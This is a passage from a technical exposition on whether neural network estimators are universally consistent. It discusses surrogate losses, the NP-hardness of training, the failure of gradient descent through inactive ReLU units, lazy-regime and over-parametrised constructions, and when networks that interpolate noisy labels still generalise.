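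Logistic loss gives the same classifier. At a = 0 and p = 0.505, the derivative of the logistic risk in a is minus the covariance and the derivative in b is p − E Y. Both are zero, and the risk is convex in a and b, so this point is the minimum. The plug-in inequality still holds, but it is useless here because the excess squared loss is about 0.25, which allows an excess error of 1.

Failures like this one must exist. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, whereas fitting a linear function by minimizing logistic or squared loss is easy. If the fitted function always gave a classifier with the fewest training errors, we could solve the NP-hard problem just as easily.

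Zhang describes a more extreme case for logistic loss. A coin lands heads with probability 0.999, and the class contains only two models, with p = 1 and p = 0.1 for heads. A single tail makes the loss of p = 1 infinite, so with enough tosses training almost certainly picks p = 0.1. The classifier then predicts tails and is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

A larger class solves both problems. Adding p = 0.999 to the two coin models makes the minimiser predict heads. In the example with three points, two rectifiers suffice, since

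f(x) = σ(−x − 1)/99 + σ(x + 1)/2

equals 1, 0 and 1 at the three points. It has zero squared loss and makes no errors. For arbitrary distributions, a growing sieve has the same effect in the limit. Zhang proved that if a class is dense in the continuous functions on the set where X lies, its lowest excess surrogate risk is zero for every posterior and for each loss in the table of losses above. On bounded closed sets, networks with one hidden layer and a continuous non-polynomial activation form such a class, by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues.

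For logistic loss, the optimal output is infinite where η = 0 or η = 1, so the proof first clips the posterior to the interval from δ to 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, clipping raises the logistic risk by at most 0.0101 and keeps the target outputs between −4.6 and 4.6. Lusin's theorem replaces this bounded target with a continuous one, which a network then approximates. Since the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, an output error of ε changes the loss by at most ε.

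For consistency, it is then enough that the estimation error for the surrogate also vanishes. If the excess logistic risk of the trained networks tends to zero, the chain of inequalities implies that their error probability tends to L*, regardless of how training found the weights.

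## Estimators trained by gradient descent

The theorems on training errors and least squares assume that the estimator is the network in the class that fits the training data best, or nearly best. Practitioners instead use gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. Whether this gives a consistent estimator depends on which network it reaches.

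### The cost of an exact minimiser

Blum and Rivest proved that training a network of only three threshold units, two hidden and one output, is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always did it quickly would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, survey the results for rectifiers with squared loss. Fitting a single rectifier is already NP-hard, and training larger networks remains hard even when the number of inputs is fixed.

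*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) shows that training a network with one hidden layer of rectifiers, two inputs and two outputs is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most researchers believe this is harder than any NP-complete problem. With non-algebraic activations, such as the logistic function, it may even be undecidable whether some weights bring the error below a given threshold, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024). *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden units is NP-hard even with one input.

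Polynomial-time algorithms exist for networks of constant size. Arora et al. found one for networks with a single hidden layer of rectifiers and one output, and Brand et al. extended it to deeper networks in which each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit. But the networks in a sieve grow without bound as the sample size increases, so these algorithms do not make the classical estimators practical.

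These hardness results all concern worst-case training sets. Typical samples could still be easy, and a consistent estimator only has to approach the minimum as the sample size grows.

### Where gradient methods stop

For rectifier networks, gradient methods usually miss the minimum because some units stay inactive throughout training. Suppose the input lies between 0 and 1, and a unit max(wx + b, 0) starts with its weight w and constant b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With probability 3/8, both b and w + b are negative, and the unit outputs 0 on the whole interval. Small changes to w and b leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and training never changes them. Among ten units, the chance that at least one is inactive is 99 per cent.

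If no network in the class equals the regression function, one more active unit always lowers the smallest possible risk, so a network with an inactive unit cannot be optimal. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) uses this to prove that, for networks with one hidden layer of rectifiers and squared loss, the probability that the risk stays above the minimum for the class tends to one as the width grows. The theorem assumes that the regression function is continuous, that X has a continuous density that is positive inside a cube and zero elsewhere, and that the initial inner weights are drawn independently from a common density that is positive near zero. It covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples, and refinements such as Adam.

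*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves the same for the training loss of deep rectifier networks, provided the training inputs are all distinct and the networks cannot fit the data exactly.

A network that misses the global minimum can still have a very small error. With 3/8 of its units inactive, a network of 100 units behaves like one of about 62. If the target is x² on [0, 1], the best piecewise linear function has a mean squared error of 6 × 10^(−11) with 100 pieces and 4 × 10^(−10) with 62. The second error is about seven times the first, but both are negligible. Jentzen and Riekert likewise note that gradient methods may find local minima whose risk approaches the global minimum as the width grows.

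Inactive units can leave a deep, narrow network unable to fit anything but a constant. Suppose each layer has two rectifiers. Their inputs from the layer before are never negative, so a unit whose two weights and constant all start negative outputs 0. Both units of a layer do so with probability at least 1/64. The layer is then dead: the network's output is the same for every x, and no gradient passes back through the layer to reactivate it. With 300 layers, the chance of at least one dead layer is above 99 per cent. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved that for rectifiers and similar activations, every architecture has a positive probability that the risk stays above the minimum for the class, and that this probability tends to one in very deep networks.

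For rectifier networks of width d + 1 and depth n^(1/3), the exact empirical risk minimiser is universally consistent, but the network trained by gradient descent from a standard normal initialisation is not. With probability tending to one, the trained network has a dead layer, so its output is constant and cannot approximate a non-constant regression function.

Wide shallow networks can also fail. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not universally consistent when trained by gradient descent on squared loss from a widely used initialisation. For a large class of distributions with one input variable, training ends with high probability in a bad local minimum, where the network essentially performs linear regression even though the target is nonlinear.

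A common initialisation sets the constants b_i to zero, so every unit has its kink at x = 0. If all inputs lie between 1 and 2, the starting network is a straight line over the data, and it stays one until some kink moves into the data. If the middle-third example is shifted to that interval, such a network errs with probability at least 1/3, as every linear classifier does. Holzmüller and Steinwart also found the effect in experiments with some multi-dimensional distributions and with stochastic gradients.

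### A shallow network that stays near its starting point

Ji and colleagues proved that a different set-up is consistent for every distribution of (X, Y) with 0/1 labels and bounded inputs. Scale the inputs to have length at most 1, and replace x by (x, 1)/√2 so that each unit has a constant term. The network has m rectifiers,

f(x) = (ρ/√m) [a_1 max(w_1·x, 0) + ... + a_m max(w_m·x, 0)].

The signs a_j are random, 1 or −1. Training changes only the inner weights w_j, which start as standard normal vectors. Ji and colleagues call the small number ρ the temperature. Gradient descent uses the average logistic loss over all n examples, with step size 4/ρ². After t steps, the estimator is the visited network with the smallest training loss.

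The factor 1/√m puts the network in the lazy regime, in which each inner weight hardly moves but the output still changes. To see how, let U be a function that assigns a vector U(v) to every possible starting weight v, and move each w_j by a_j U(w_j)/(ρ√m). If the same units stay switched on, the output at x changes by

(1/m) × the sum of U(w_j)·x over all units with w_j·x ≥ 0.

The factors ρ and a_j cancel, leaving an average over m random units. For large m, this average is close to the expected value of U(v)·x over the half-space v·x ≥ 0, so movements of order 1/√m are enough to produce any function of this form. The starting weights determine which units are on at x, and training only chooses the coefficients of a linear model. Since the logistic loss is convex in those coefficients, gradient descent does not get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

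Call the function that U produces the reference model. Let L_U be its logistic risk, D its excess logistic risk, and R the largest of 4, ρ and the maximum length of U(v). With probability at least 1 − 25δ, the excess logistic risk of the trained network is at most

D + (e^(τ_1 + τ_0) − 1) L_U + e^(τ_1) R²/(8t) + e^(τ_1) (ρB + R) τ_n.

Here B bounds how far the whole weight matrix moves. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ, the three small quantities have the following orders.

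| Quantity | Order | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ_n | d^(3/2) / √n | The sample is finite |
| τ_1 | ρ B^(4/3) √d / m^(1/6) | Some units switch on or off during training |
| τ_0 | ρ + √d / m^(1/4) | The starting output is random and the width is finite |

The theorem requires m ≥ log(emd) and τ_1 ≤ 2. If the user sets no limit on the distance,

B = 3R/ρ + (4e/ρ) √t √(e^(τ_0) L_U + R τ_n).

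The term R²/(8t) comes from a standard inequality for gradient descent on a convex loss. For any point z, the best training loss found in t steps of size s from a starting point v_0 exceeds the loss at z by at most |v_0 − z|²/(2ts). The reference weights lie within R/ρ of the start, so taking them as z, with s = 4/ρ², gives the bound R²/(8t). The same inequality bounds how far the weights move before the training loss falls to that of the reference model.

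The temperature suppresses the network's random initial output, which has standard deviation ρ|x|/√2 at x. With ρ = 1 and |x| = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the initial network might predict a probability of 0.67 where the posterior is one half.

Early stopping limits B, which grows like √t. More steps reduce R²/(8t) but let the weights travel further, which raises τ_1 and the last term of the bound. When η(x) = x, for example, no predictor has a logistic risk below ½, but a wide enough network can bring its training loss close to zero by fitting the random labels. The theorem covers networks whose training stops long before this, when their training loss is about as low as the reference model's. On noisy data, very wide networks have weights near the starting point that fit every label, but these lie outside the region that gradient descent reaches before it stops.

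### Width and number of steps

For consistency, the reference model has to come arbitrarily close to any posterior. Ji and colleagues use Lusin's theorem to replace the posterior with a continuous function, and then a version of Barron's integral formula to find a U with finite R. Because U depends neither on the sample nor on the starting weights, the proof can hold it fixed while n and m grow, and then repeat the argument with a better U. The schedule is, for any ξ strictly between 0 and 1,

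m = n^((40/3)(1 − ξ)), ρ = m^(−1/8), t = n^(1 − ξ)/8,

with no limit on the distance. With probability one, the logistic risk then tends to its minimum, the error probability to L*, and the estimated probability to η in mean square.

| n | ξ | Width m | Steps t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 10^20 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 10^4 | 0.25 |
| 10^6 | 0.5 | 10^40 | 125 |
| 10^6 | 0.9 | 10^8 | 0.5 |

The rows with ξ = 0.9 have a feasible width but less than one step of training, so the estimator is still the random starting network. The schedule implies m = (8t)^(40/3) for every ξ, so one step requires 2^40 units, about a trillion, and 100 steps require more than 10^38.

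A few steps can be enough because each one is very large. In the first row, ρ is about 0.003 and the step size is 400,000. In the linear model, one such step can change the output at any x by up to 4, and four steps move the whole weight matrix by at most about 5,000. Over 10^20 units, this is a root mean square movement of 5 × 10^(−7) per unit, while the entries of each w_j start with a typical size of 1.

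For n = 1,000 and d = 10, the bound does not apply even to a network with 10^20 units. With the proof's constants, τ_1 is more than 70 at that width, and it falls below the permitted 2 only for widths above 10^33. The sample is also too small for the bound to be informative. The factor d^(3/2)/√n is 1, and the bound multiplies it by at least 4, while the constant prediction p = ½ has an excess logistic risk of at most 0.69.

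Some distributions need far less width. To reach an excess risk of order ε from at least 1/ε² examples, Ji and colleagues give three widths, again without constants:

- about R^8 if some reference model has a logistic risk of at most ε, so that the labels are almost free of noise;
- ε^(−8) for noisy labels, if the user knows how far from the start to stop;
- ε^(−40/3) for noisy labels without that knowledge.

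For ε = 0.1, the last two are 10^8 and about 2 × 10^13 units.

Ji and colleagues also measured R/√n in practice. They trained the linear model with frozen features to tell handwritten digits apart until this ratio was about one half, and got test risks of 0.01 for 1 against 5 and 0.08 for 3 against 5. They take this as a sign that such bounds can be informative, but the ratio leaves out the factor d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for images of 784 pixels.

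### Deep networks with random features

Selina Drews and Michael Kohler proved consistency for a deep network and regression. The result in Drews and Kohler (2024), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, covers every distribution with E Y² finite, including those with unbounded inputs. The estimator is a weighted sum of K_n small networks computed side by side,

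f(x) = v_1 f_1(x) + ... + v_K f_K(x), with K = K_n.

Each f_j has the logistic activation, L ≥ 2 layers and r ≥ 2d units per layer. Training goes as follows:

1. Set all outer weights v_j to 0. Draw the weights between hidden layers uniformly from ±20d (log n)² and the input weights uniformly from ±n^τ, where 0 < τ < 1/(d + 1).
2. Form the average squared error, leaving out training inputs outside the cube [−c_1 log n, c_1 log n]^d, and add the penalty c_2 (v_1² + ... + v_K²).
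3. Run gradient descent on all the weights with step size 1/Λ_n, where Λ_n ≥ (log n)^(10L + 10) K_n^(3/2), for c_4 Λ_n log n steps, rounded up.
4. Clip the result to ±c_3 log n and set it to 0 outside the cube.

If K_n/(n^r log n) → ∞ and K_n grows more slowly than some power of n, the estimate is weakly universally consistent, meaning that the expected squared distance between it and m tends to zero.

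The proof relies on finding subnetworks that approximate the indicator functions of small cubes. For the cube with sides from u_i to v_i, two units per coordinate check whether x_i is above u_i and below v_i, so r must be at least 2d. A unit in the next layer adds up the 2d outputs with weight 8(log n)² each and subtracts 8(log n)²(2d − ½). The sum is 4(log n)² if all 2d conditions hold and at most about −4(log n)² if one fails, so the unit outputs nearly 1 inside the cube and nearly 0 outside. A weighted sum of these outputs approximates a piecewise constant function.

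Gradient descent does not have to build these indicators, because with many more than n^r log n subnetworks, all the required ones are present at initialization with probability tending to one. Each indicator still works if every weight is off by up to log n. A random input weight falls that close to its target with probability of order log n/n^τ, and each subnetwork has r(d + 1) input weights. Since τ(d + 1) < 1, a random subnetwork works as a given indicator with probability greater than n^(−r) for large n.

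Training then has to find the outer weights v_j. With the inner weights held fixed, the penalised loss is a convex quadratic in the v_j, and each step multiplies the gap to the comparison network by 1 − 2c_2/Λ_n. After c_4 Λ_n log n steps, the gap is at most n^(−2 c_2 c_4) times its initial size.

The penalty does not tend to zero, which would normally bias the estimate. The proof avoids the bias by using many copies of each indicator. Spreading a weight α evenly over N copies leaves the output unchanged but reduces the sum of squares from α² to α²/N.

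Gradient descent hardly changes the inner weights. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", in contrast to representation learning. Each step lowers the loss by at least Λ_n/2 times the step's squared length, so the whole weight vector moves at most √(2 c_4 log n) times the square root of the starting loss. With n = 1,000, c_4 = 1 and responses whose mean square is 1, this distance is below 4, whereas for d = 10 the weights between hidden layers start anywhere between −9,500 and 9,500.

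The excess parameters do not harm the estimation error, because the proof measures complexity by smoothness. The logistic function has bounded derivatives of every order, so on small cubes the network is close to a polynomial of degree k − 1. K_n appears in the covering number only to the power d/(2k), inside an exponent that must stay well below n. If d = 10, τ = 1/12 and K_n = n^21, any k above 630 is enough, with constants that depend on k.

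### The size of the guess

A computer could in principle run this estimator, unlike an exact minimiser of the squared error, but the computation is far too large in practice. For d = 10 the width r is at least 20, so for n = 1,000 the quantity n^r log n is at least about 7 × 10^60. The growth condition concerns the limit and does not fix K_n for any one sample size, but it suggests using more than 10^60 subnetworks. With L = 2 and c_4 = 1, training them would take about 10^117 steps. Even d = 1 and r = 2 would require about 7 million subnetworks and 10^36 steps.

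The argument does not apply at such sample sizes. Even on the coarsest grid in the proof, whose cubes have side 1, the indicators for d = 10 need input weights of 160 (log n)², which lie outside the starting range ±n^τ until n exceeds 10^73.

A later paper removes the penalty. Drews and Kohler (2023), in *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, assume that X is bounded and E Y² is finite, and again prove that the expected squared distance from m tends to zero. The changes to the procedure are small:

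- The input weights start in the wider range ±8d (log n)² n^τ, with τ = 1/(d + 1).
- The number of steps t_n is at least K_n^(3/2) (log n)^(6L + 5), and the step size is 1/t_n.
- K_n/n^(r + 2) must tend to infinity, while K_n still grows more slowly than some power of n.

For d = 10 and n = 1,000, this suggests more than 10^66 subnetworks. Without a penalty, the argument uses convexity instead. If the inner weights stayed fixed, the inequality that gives R²/(8t) for the shallow network would bound the excess training loss by half the sum of squares of the comparison network's outer weights. Splitting each outer weight across enough copies of its subnetwork makes that sum as small as desired.

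### Training that changes the features

Gradient descent trains only the inner weights in one proof and all the weights in the other, but both networks act as linear models on features that come from the random initialization. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, note that learning the inner weights "is not important" in this line of work, and that Gonon (2021) does not train them at all. The proof for the penalised deep network also works, with fewer steps, if the inner weights are frozen. The estimator is then ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients) on K_n random features.

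Ordinary training differs in most of these respects. Practitioners use far fewer units, smaller steps and random batches, train for thousands of steps or more, and often continue until the training loss is close to zero. The inner weights then change substantially, which can greatly reduce the number of units needed. Suppose η depends on x only through a·x, for an unknown direction a in ten dimensions. Training can turn a unit towards a, while a random direction lies within 10 degrees of a with probability of about one in 50 million. Random features do not need 50 million units per useful direction, because combinations of badly aligned units can also approximate η. They do need a wider network, however, since their directions are not learned.

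The dimension complexity of a class of classifiers is the smallest number of fixed features with which linear rules can represent every member of the class. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) concludes that this number is not a universal lower bound on the running time of gradient-based training. This supports the view that networks can learn some classes with less computation than any linear method on fixed features would need to represent them. However, running time on particular classes is a separate question from consistency for every distribution.

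Most recent convergence theorems for training still rely on the neighbourhood of the starting point:

- *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) treats smooth regression functions. It compares gradient descent on the network with gradient descent on its linear Taylor polynomial, and shows that a good network probably lies close to the initial one.
- Kohler and colleagues replace independent examples with a sequence in which dependence fades exponentially with distance. They need bounded inputs, a smooth regression function and responses with very light tails, and in return the size of the network and the number of steps only have to grow polynomially in n.
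- *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) adds random noise to stochastic gradient steps and gives conditions on the probability that the weights leave the lazy regime.

For image classifiers, *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent* (2024) extends the over-parametrised approach to random batches, and notes that adjusting the inner weights is not important in the earlier results it builds on. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* (2023), by Kohler and Krzyżak, derives a convergence rate for transformers. A rate over a restricted class of distributions does not imply universal consistency.

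For independent data, exact least-squares networks can exploit a regression function that is a composition of simple functions of a few variables each. Kohler and colleagues also note that nobody has shown gradient descent can do so unless the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with the sample. Ji and colleagues leave open whether, in classification, some training procedure can stop before it fits the noise and still beat random features in some generality.

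## Networks that fit every training label

Ji and colleagues obtain consistency by stopping gradient descent before the network fits the noise. According to *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019), practitioners commonly choose a very large network instead and train it until the training error is almost zero. If some training labels are wrong, such a network reproduces those too. Whether its error can still approach the Bayes risk depends on what it predicts between the training points.

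### The cost of copying noisy labels

The nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest method that fits every label. With η(x) = x, its error tends to 1/3 instead of the optimal 1/4. The excess error is easier to explain if the correct label is 0 everywhere and noise flips each label with probability 0.1, so that η = 0.1 and L* = 0.1. The rule then errs when noise has flipped either the copied label or the new one, but not both, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The excess is 0.08 because the rule predicts 1 on about a tenth of the space, where the error probability is higher by |2η − 1| = 0.8. More data makes these wrong patches smaller and more numerous, but they still cover about a tenth of the space. If the correct label varies with x, the error still tends to 0.18 as the sample grows.

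With one input, n rectifiers can join neighbouring training points by straight lines. Thresholded at one half, this function switches its prediction halfway between neighbours with different labels, so it classifies as the nearest-neighbour rule does. As a regression estimate it does slightly better than that rule, because it averages two noisy responses. At a fraction u of the way between two neighbours, the noise in the prediction has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², where σ² is the noise variance of a single response. The average over u is ⅔σ², compared with σ² for copying the nearest response. With flipped labels σ² is 0.09, so the excess risk is 0.06 for joining the points and 0.09 for copying the nearest response, and neither shrinks with n.

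### Local rules in one dimension

Ji and colleagues proved that this problem affects a whole family of rules, called local interpolation rules, when there is one input variable. With labels −1 and 1, a local interpolation rule is a function f that equals the label at every training point and keeps the same sign between neighbouring training points with the same label. Between neighbours with different labels, f can take any values.

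For a noisy distribution, there is a constant c > 0 such that, once n ≥ log(1/δ)/c, with probability at least 1 − δ every local interpolation rule has error probability at least L* + c. The proof assumes that the posterior is continuous and somewhere takes a value other than 0, ½ or 1, because there is no noise to fit at 0 and 1, and every prediction is equally good at ½.

The argument uses neighbouring training points that both have the wrong label. In the example with η = 0.1 and X uniform on [0, 1], noise flips both labels of a neighbouring pair with probability 0.01. With 1,000 training points there are about ten such pairs, and the gaps between the two points of each pair together cover about 1 per cent of the interval. A local rule has to predict the wrong label throughout these gaps, so its excess error is at least about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The nearest-neighbour rule has ten times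 as much excess error. Most of it comes from gaps where one endpoint has the right label and the other the wrong one, and there a better local rule could predict 0 almost everywhere.

The result holds for all local rules at once, including one chosen with full knowledge of η. However, it doesn't show that trained networks are local rules. Ji and colleagues stress that even if they were, the result would cover only the one-dimensional case. In higher dimensions, two neighbours don't bound an interval on which a rule must choose a label.

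### Narrow spikes

The proposition does not cover a rule that changes sign between two neighbours with the same wrong label. In the example, let f predict 0 everywhere except within a tiny distance of each training point labelled 1. This f fits every label, and its error probability is close to 0.1 because a new X rarely falls within that distance of a training point.

The same trick works in any dimension and with networks. Start with some network g, and suppose for now that no input repeats. Let r be half the smallest distance between two training inputs, and add to g one spike per training point:

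f(x) = g(x) + h_1 s_1(x) + ... + h_n s_n(x), where s_i(x) = max(1 − |x − X_i|₁/r, 0) and h_i = Y_i − g(X_i).

Here |x − X_i|₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in the d coordinates. Each absolute value takes two rectifiers and the outer maximum takes one more, so a spike needs 2d + 1 units in two layers. The spikes do not overlap, so f(X_i) = Y_i for every i.

For every distribution of X, a new X lands inside a spike with probability at most 2/(n + 1). If X lands in a spike, it is closer to that spike's centre than any two training inputs are to each other, so X belongs to every closest pair among the n + 1 points. At most two points can belong to every closest pair, and all n + 1 are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be X.

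If g_n is a universally consistent network classifier, such as the one in Farago and Lugosi's theorem, the spikes therefore raise its error probability by at most 2/(n + 1). For n = 10,000 and d = 10, this bound is about 0.0002, and the spikes use 210,000 rectifiers. The resulting network fits every training label, and its error probability has the same limit as that of g_n.

But the spikes work with any g, so the result can be as bad as the opposite of the Bayes classifier, with an error probability near 1 − L*, as in the earlier example with slabs around training points. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* proves that, for certain large function classes, some minimisers with zero training error have very good statistical guarantees and others fail in the worst possible way. The same is true of sufficiently large deep networks. An interpolating network can therefore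 be consistent, but it is harder to determine which interpolating network a given training method selects.

### Repeated inputs

Spikes are harmless when a new X almost never coincides with a training input, but this condition fails when X takes only a limited number of values. Kohler and Krzyżak (2021) used this fact in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks minimizing the empirical risk do not generalize well* to prove a lower bound on the error in regression. The bound applies to every estimate with a very small training error, regardless of how it is computed.

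When an input repeats with different responses, no function can fit them all. The lowest possible average squared error on the training data belongs to functions that return the average response at each training input. The theorem assumes that the estimate comes within κ_n of this lowest value whenever distinct training inputs are at least 1/(n + 1)³ apart and the random initial weights fall in some set of good ones. Then for every n ≥ 10 there is a distribution with X in the unit cube, Y equal to −1 or 1 and m(x) = 0 everywhere for which

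E(m_n(X) − m(X))² ≥ 1/10 − n κ_n − ½ P(bad initial weights).

An earlier version, *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* (2019), has 1/5 instead of 1/10 because its proof omits a factor of one half.

X is uniform on n points, whose first coordinates are 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, and Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of X. About 37 per cent of the points occur exactly once in the sample. At each of these, the estimate must be close to −1 or 1, although the correct value is 0. At a point that occurs N times, the average of the N labels has mean square 1/N. Summing over the possible values of N gives a squared error of about 0.48 for an exact minimiser when n is large, so the theorem's 1/10 is conservative.

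Stopping slightly short of the lowest training error does not help much. If the training error exceeds the lowest value by 0.01, the root mean square distance from zero falls by at most 0.1, from 0.70 to 0.60, and the squared error is still about 0.35. The true regression function has a training error of 1 and the lowest attainable is about 0.37, so an estimate close to the lowest value has mostly fitted noise in the labels. For this distribution the factor n in front of κ_n is unnecessary, since the average over the n points is at most the average over the sample.

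The chance that new data repeat the training inputs matters most here. Each training input has probability 1/n of being the next X, so errors at the training inputs affect a sizeable part of the distribution. If X had a density, the same errors would not affect the risk. Kohler and Krzyżak therefore see no conflict with a 2018 theorem of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, in which an interpolating method reaches the best possible rate for regression, because the theorem assumes a density bounded away from zero and infinity.

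The lower bound uses a different distribution for each sample size n, one with n points, so it does not rule out consistency for a fixed distribution. For a fixed distribution on, say, 1,000 points, every point eventually occurs many times, the average responses converge to m, and the interpolating estimate is consistent. The same holds for a distribution on a countably infinite set of points, because the total probability of the unseen points shrinks to zero. If each spike is set to the average response at its input, or to the majority label in classification, the spiked networks remain universally consistent for classification and for regression with bounded Y. The bound of 2/(n + 1) still applies to any new X that lands in a spike without matching a training input.

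The theorem does rule out a uniform guarantee over the class of all distributions with X in the unit cube, a bound on the average of Y² given X, and a regression function with smoothness p (for p = 1, a bounded slope). Some estimators have a worst-case squared error over this class that falls like n^(−2p/(2p + d)). For estimators that nearly minimise the training error, the worst-case error stays above a positive constant however large n is. "Do not generalize well" in the paper's title refers to this worst case, in which X can have any distribution on the cube. A categorical variable with about as many values as there are records, such as a postcode in a small survey, comes close to the bad case.

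### Gradient descent that reaches the fit

Kohler and Krzyżak also show that gradient descent can train a network to such a fit. The network has much the same architecture as the later estimator of Drews and Kohler, with L layers and r units per layer in each subnetwork. The output weights again start at 0, but all other initial weights are drawn uniformly from [−n⁴, n⁴]. The result assumes that the inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d, that distinct inputs are at least 1/(n + 1)³ apart and that no response exceeds n² in absolute value. For large n, the training error then ends within 1/(n log n) of the lowest possible value, with probability at least 1 − 1/n over the initial weights.

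The large starting range of the input weights lets the network memorise the training labels. With enough subnetworks, each training input has at least one whose output is nearly 1 there and nearly 0 at every other training input. These outputs are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients almost vanish, and the inner weights of these subnetworks barely move. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the output weights as in linear regression. Drews and Kohler start the input weights in a much smaller range, so their subnetworks cannot isolate single points.

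The sizes are again far too large for practical use. Even for d = 1, L = 2 and r = 2, the theorem uses n^37 subnetworks and 2n^97 steps, which for ten training examples means 10^37 subnetworks. With κ_n = 1/(n log n), the published lower bound on the error is positive only when log n exceeds 10, which requires more than about 22,000 examples.

### Tempered overfitting

Spikes can make interpolation harmless, but common methods do not produce them by default. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar et al., 2022) sorts interpolating methods by how their risk on noisy data changes as the sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the risk tends to the Bayes risk, tempered if it settles at a finite value above the Bayes risk, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. The nearest-neighbour rule, with a risk of 0.18 when the Bayes risk is 0.10, is tempered.

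Much of this work concerns kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum

f(x) = w_1 k(x, X_1) + ... + w_n k(x, X_n).

The kernel k(x, z) is a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs, such as the Laplace kernel e^(−|x − z|). Let K be the matrix with entries k(X_i, X_j). Solving Kw = Y gives a function that fits every response. Solving (K + ρI)w = Y with ρ > 0 gives ridge regression, which smooths the noise and does not interpolate. Mallinar and co-workers found that the interpolating solution is tempered for kernels whose eigenvalues decay as a power law, including the Laplace kernel and the kernels that describe very wide rectifier networks in the lazy regime. In their experiments, deep networks trained to zero error were also tempered, while networks stopped early were benign.

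Kohler and Krzyżak cite a 2020 paper by Schmidt-Hieber showing that, in a simplified over-parametrised setting, gradient descent converges to a spline through the data. The estimate is therefore inconsistent even when X is uniform on a cube, a case the lower bound for repeated inputs does not cover. They say it is unclear whether the result holds outside the simplified setting.

Haas, Holzmüller and co-workers (2023) showed in *Mind the spikes* that, when the input dimension is fixed, the size of the estimator's derivatives separates benign from tempered overfitting. Overfitting on noisy data can be benign if the derivatives may be very large, but not if they stay moderate. Earlier work had suggested that kernel methods overfit benignly only when the dimension grows with the sample size.

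Their construction is similar to the spikes above. It replaces the kernel k with k + ρs, where s(x, z) is 1 when x = z and falls to practically zero a tiny distance away. At the training inputs, the extra term adds ρ to the diagonal of K, so the weights solve (K + ρI)w = Y, as in ridge regression. Away from the training inputs, the prediction is practically the ridge prediction. At each X_i, the extra term adds a spike of height ρw_i, which equals Y_i minus the ridge prediction. The method therefore fits every training label and can still converge at the best possible rate.

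Haas and co-workers extended this to infinitely wide networks. Such networks do not overfit benignly with the ordinary rectifier, but they do if a small, very fast ripple is added to the activation function, because the ripple supplies the narrow kernel. This is more an existence proof than a practical method, since the good predictions come from the smooth part and a ridge penalty could produce them instead. Other interpolating kernels avoid the problem by becoming infinite at the training points, and these appear in the theory of infinitely deep classifiers.

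### Ko and Huo's theorem

Ko and Huo go further, claiming that ordinary interpolating rectifier networks with width or depth at least n are universally consistent when selected using logistic loss. If correct, this would be the most striking result about interpolating networks in fixed dimension.

The result concerns an exact minimiser among networks that have at most c_d n nonzero weights, where c_d depends only on d, and whose weights are all bounded in absolute value by π(c_d n) for some increasing function π. The architecture may have any number of unused units.

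The minimiser of the average logistic loss fits every training label. Some network in the class has logistic loss at most (log 2)/n at each of the n training points, so the minimiser's average loss is also at most (log 2)/n. Its total loss is then at most log 2, so no single point can have a loss above log 2, as a misclassified point would.

This step needs distinct inputs, because no classifier can fit an input that occurs twice with different labels. Even if the inputs are distinct, a network with weights below π(c_d n) may be unable to separate two extremely close inputs with different labels by enough. So the minimiser does not interpolate for every distribution, although the theorem's proof assumes it does. That alone would not make the minimiser inconsistent.

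The slab classifiers exposed the more serious gap in Ko and Huo's proof. This objection comes from an independent check of the proof, not from a published criticism. The proof requires every network with risk at least L* + ε to make training errors when n is large. The minimiser makes none, so its risk would then have to be below L* + ε.

This fails even without label noise. Let X be uniform on the unit square, and let Y = 1 when the second coordinate is at least one half, so that L* = 0. A network with n rectifiers and about 3n nonzero weights can ignore the second coordinate and interpolate linearly in the first, with output h at training points labelled 1 and −h at those labelled 0. It fits every label, and for h above log(n/log 2), about 7.3 when n = 1,000, its loss at each training point is below (log 2)/n. At a new point it predicts the label of the training point with the closest first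 coordinate. Labels depend only on the second coordinate, which is independent of the first, so the network is wrong half the time at every sample size. The smallest training error among bad networks is therefore zero for every sample.

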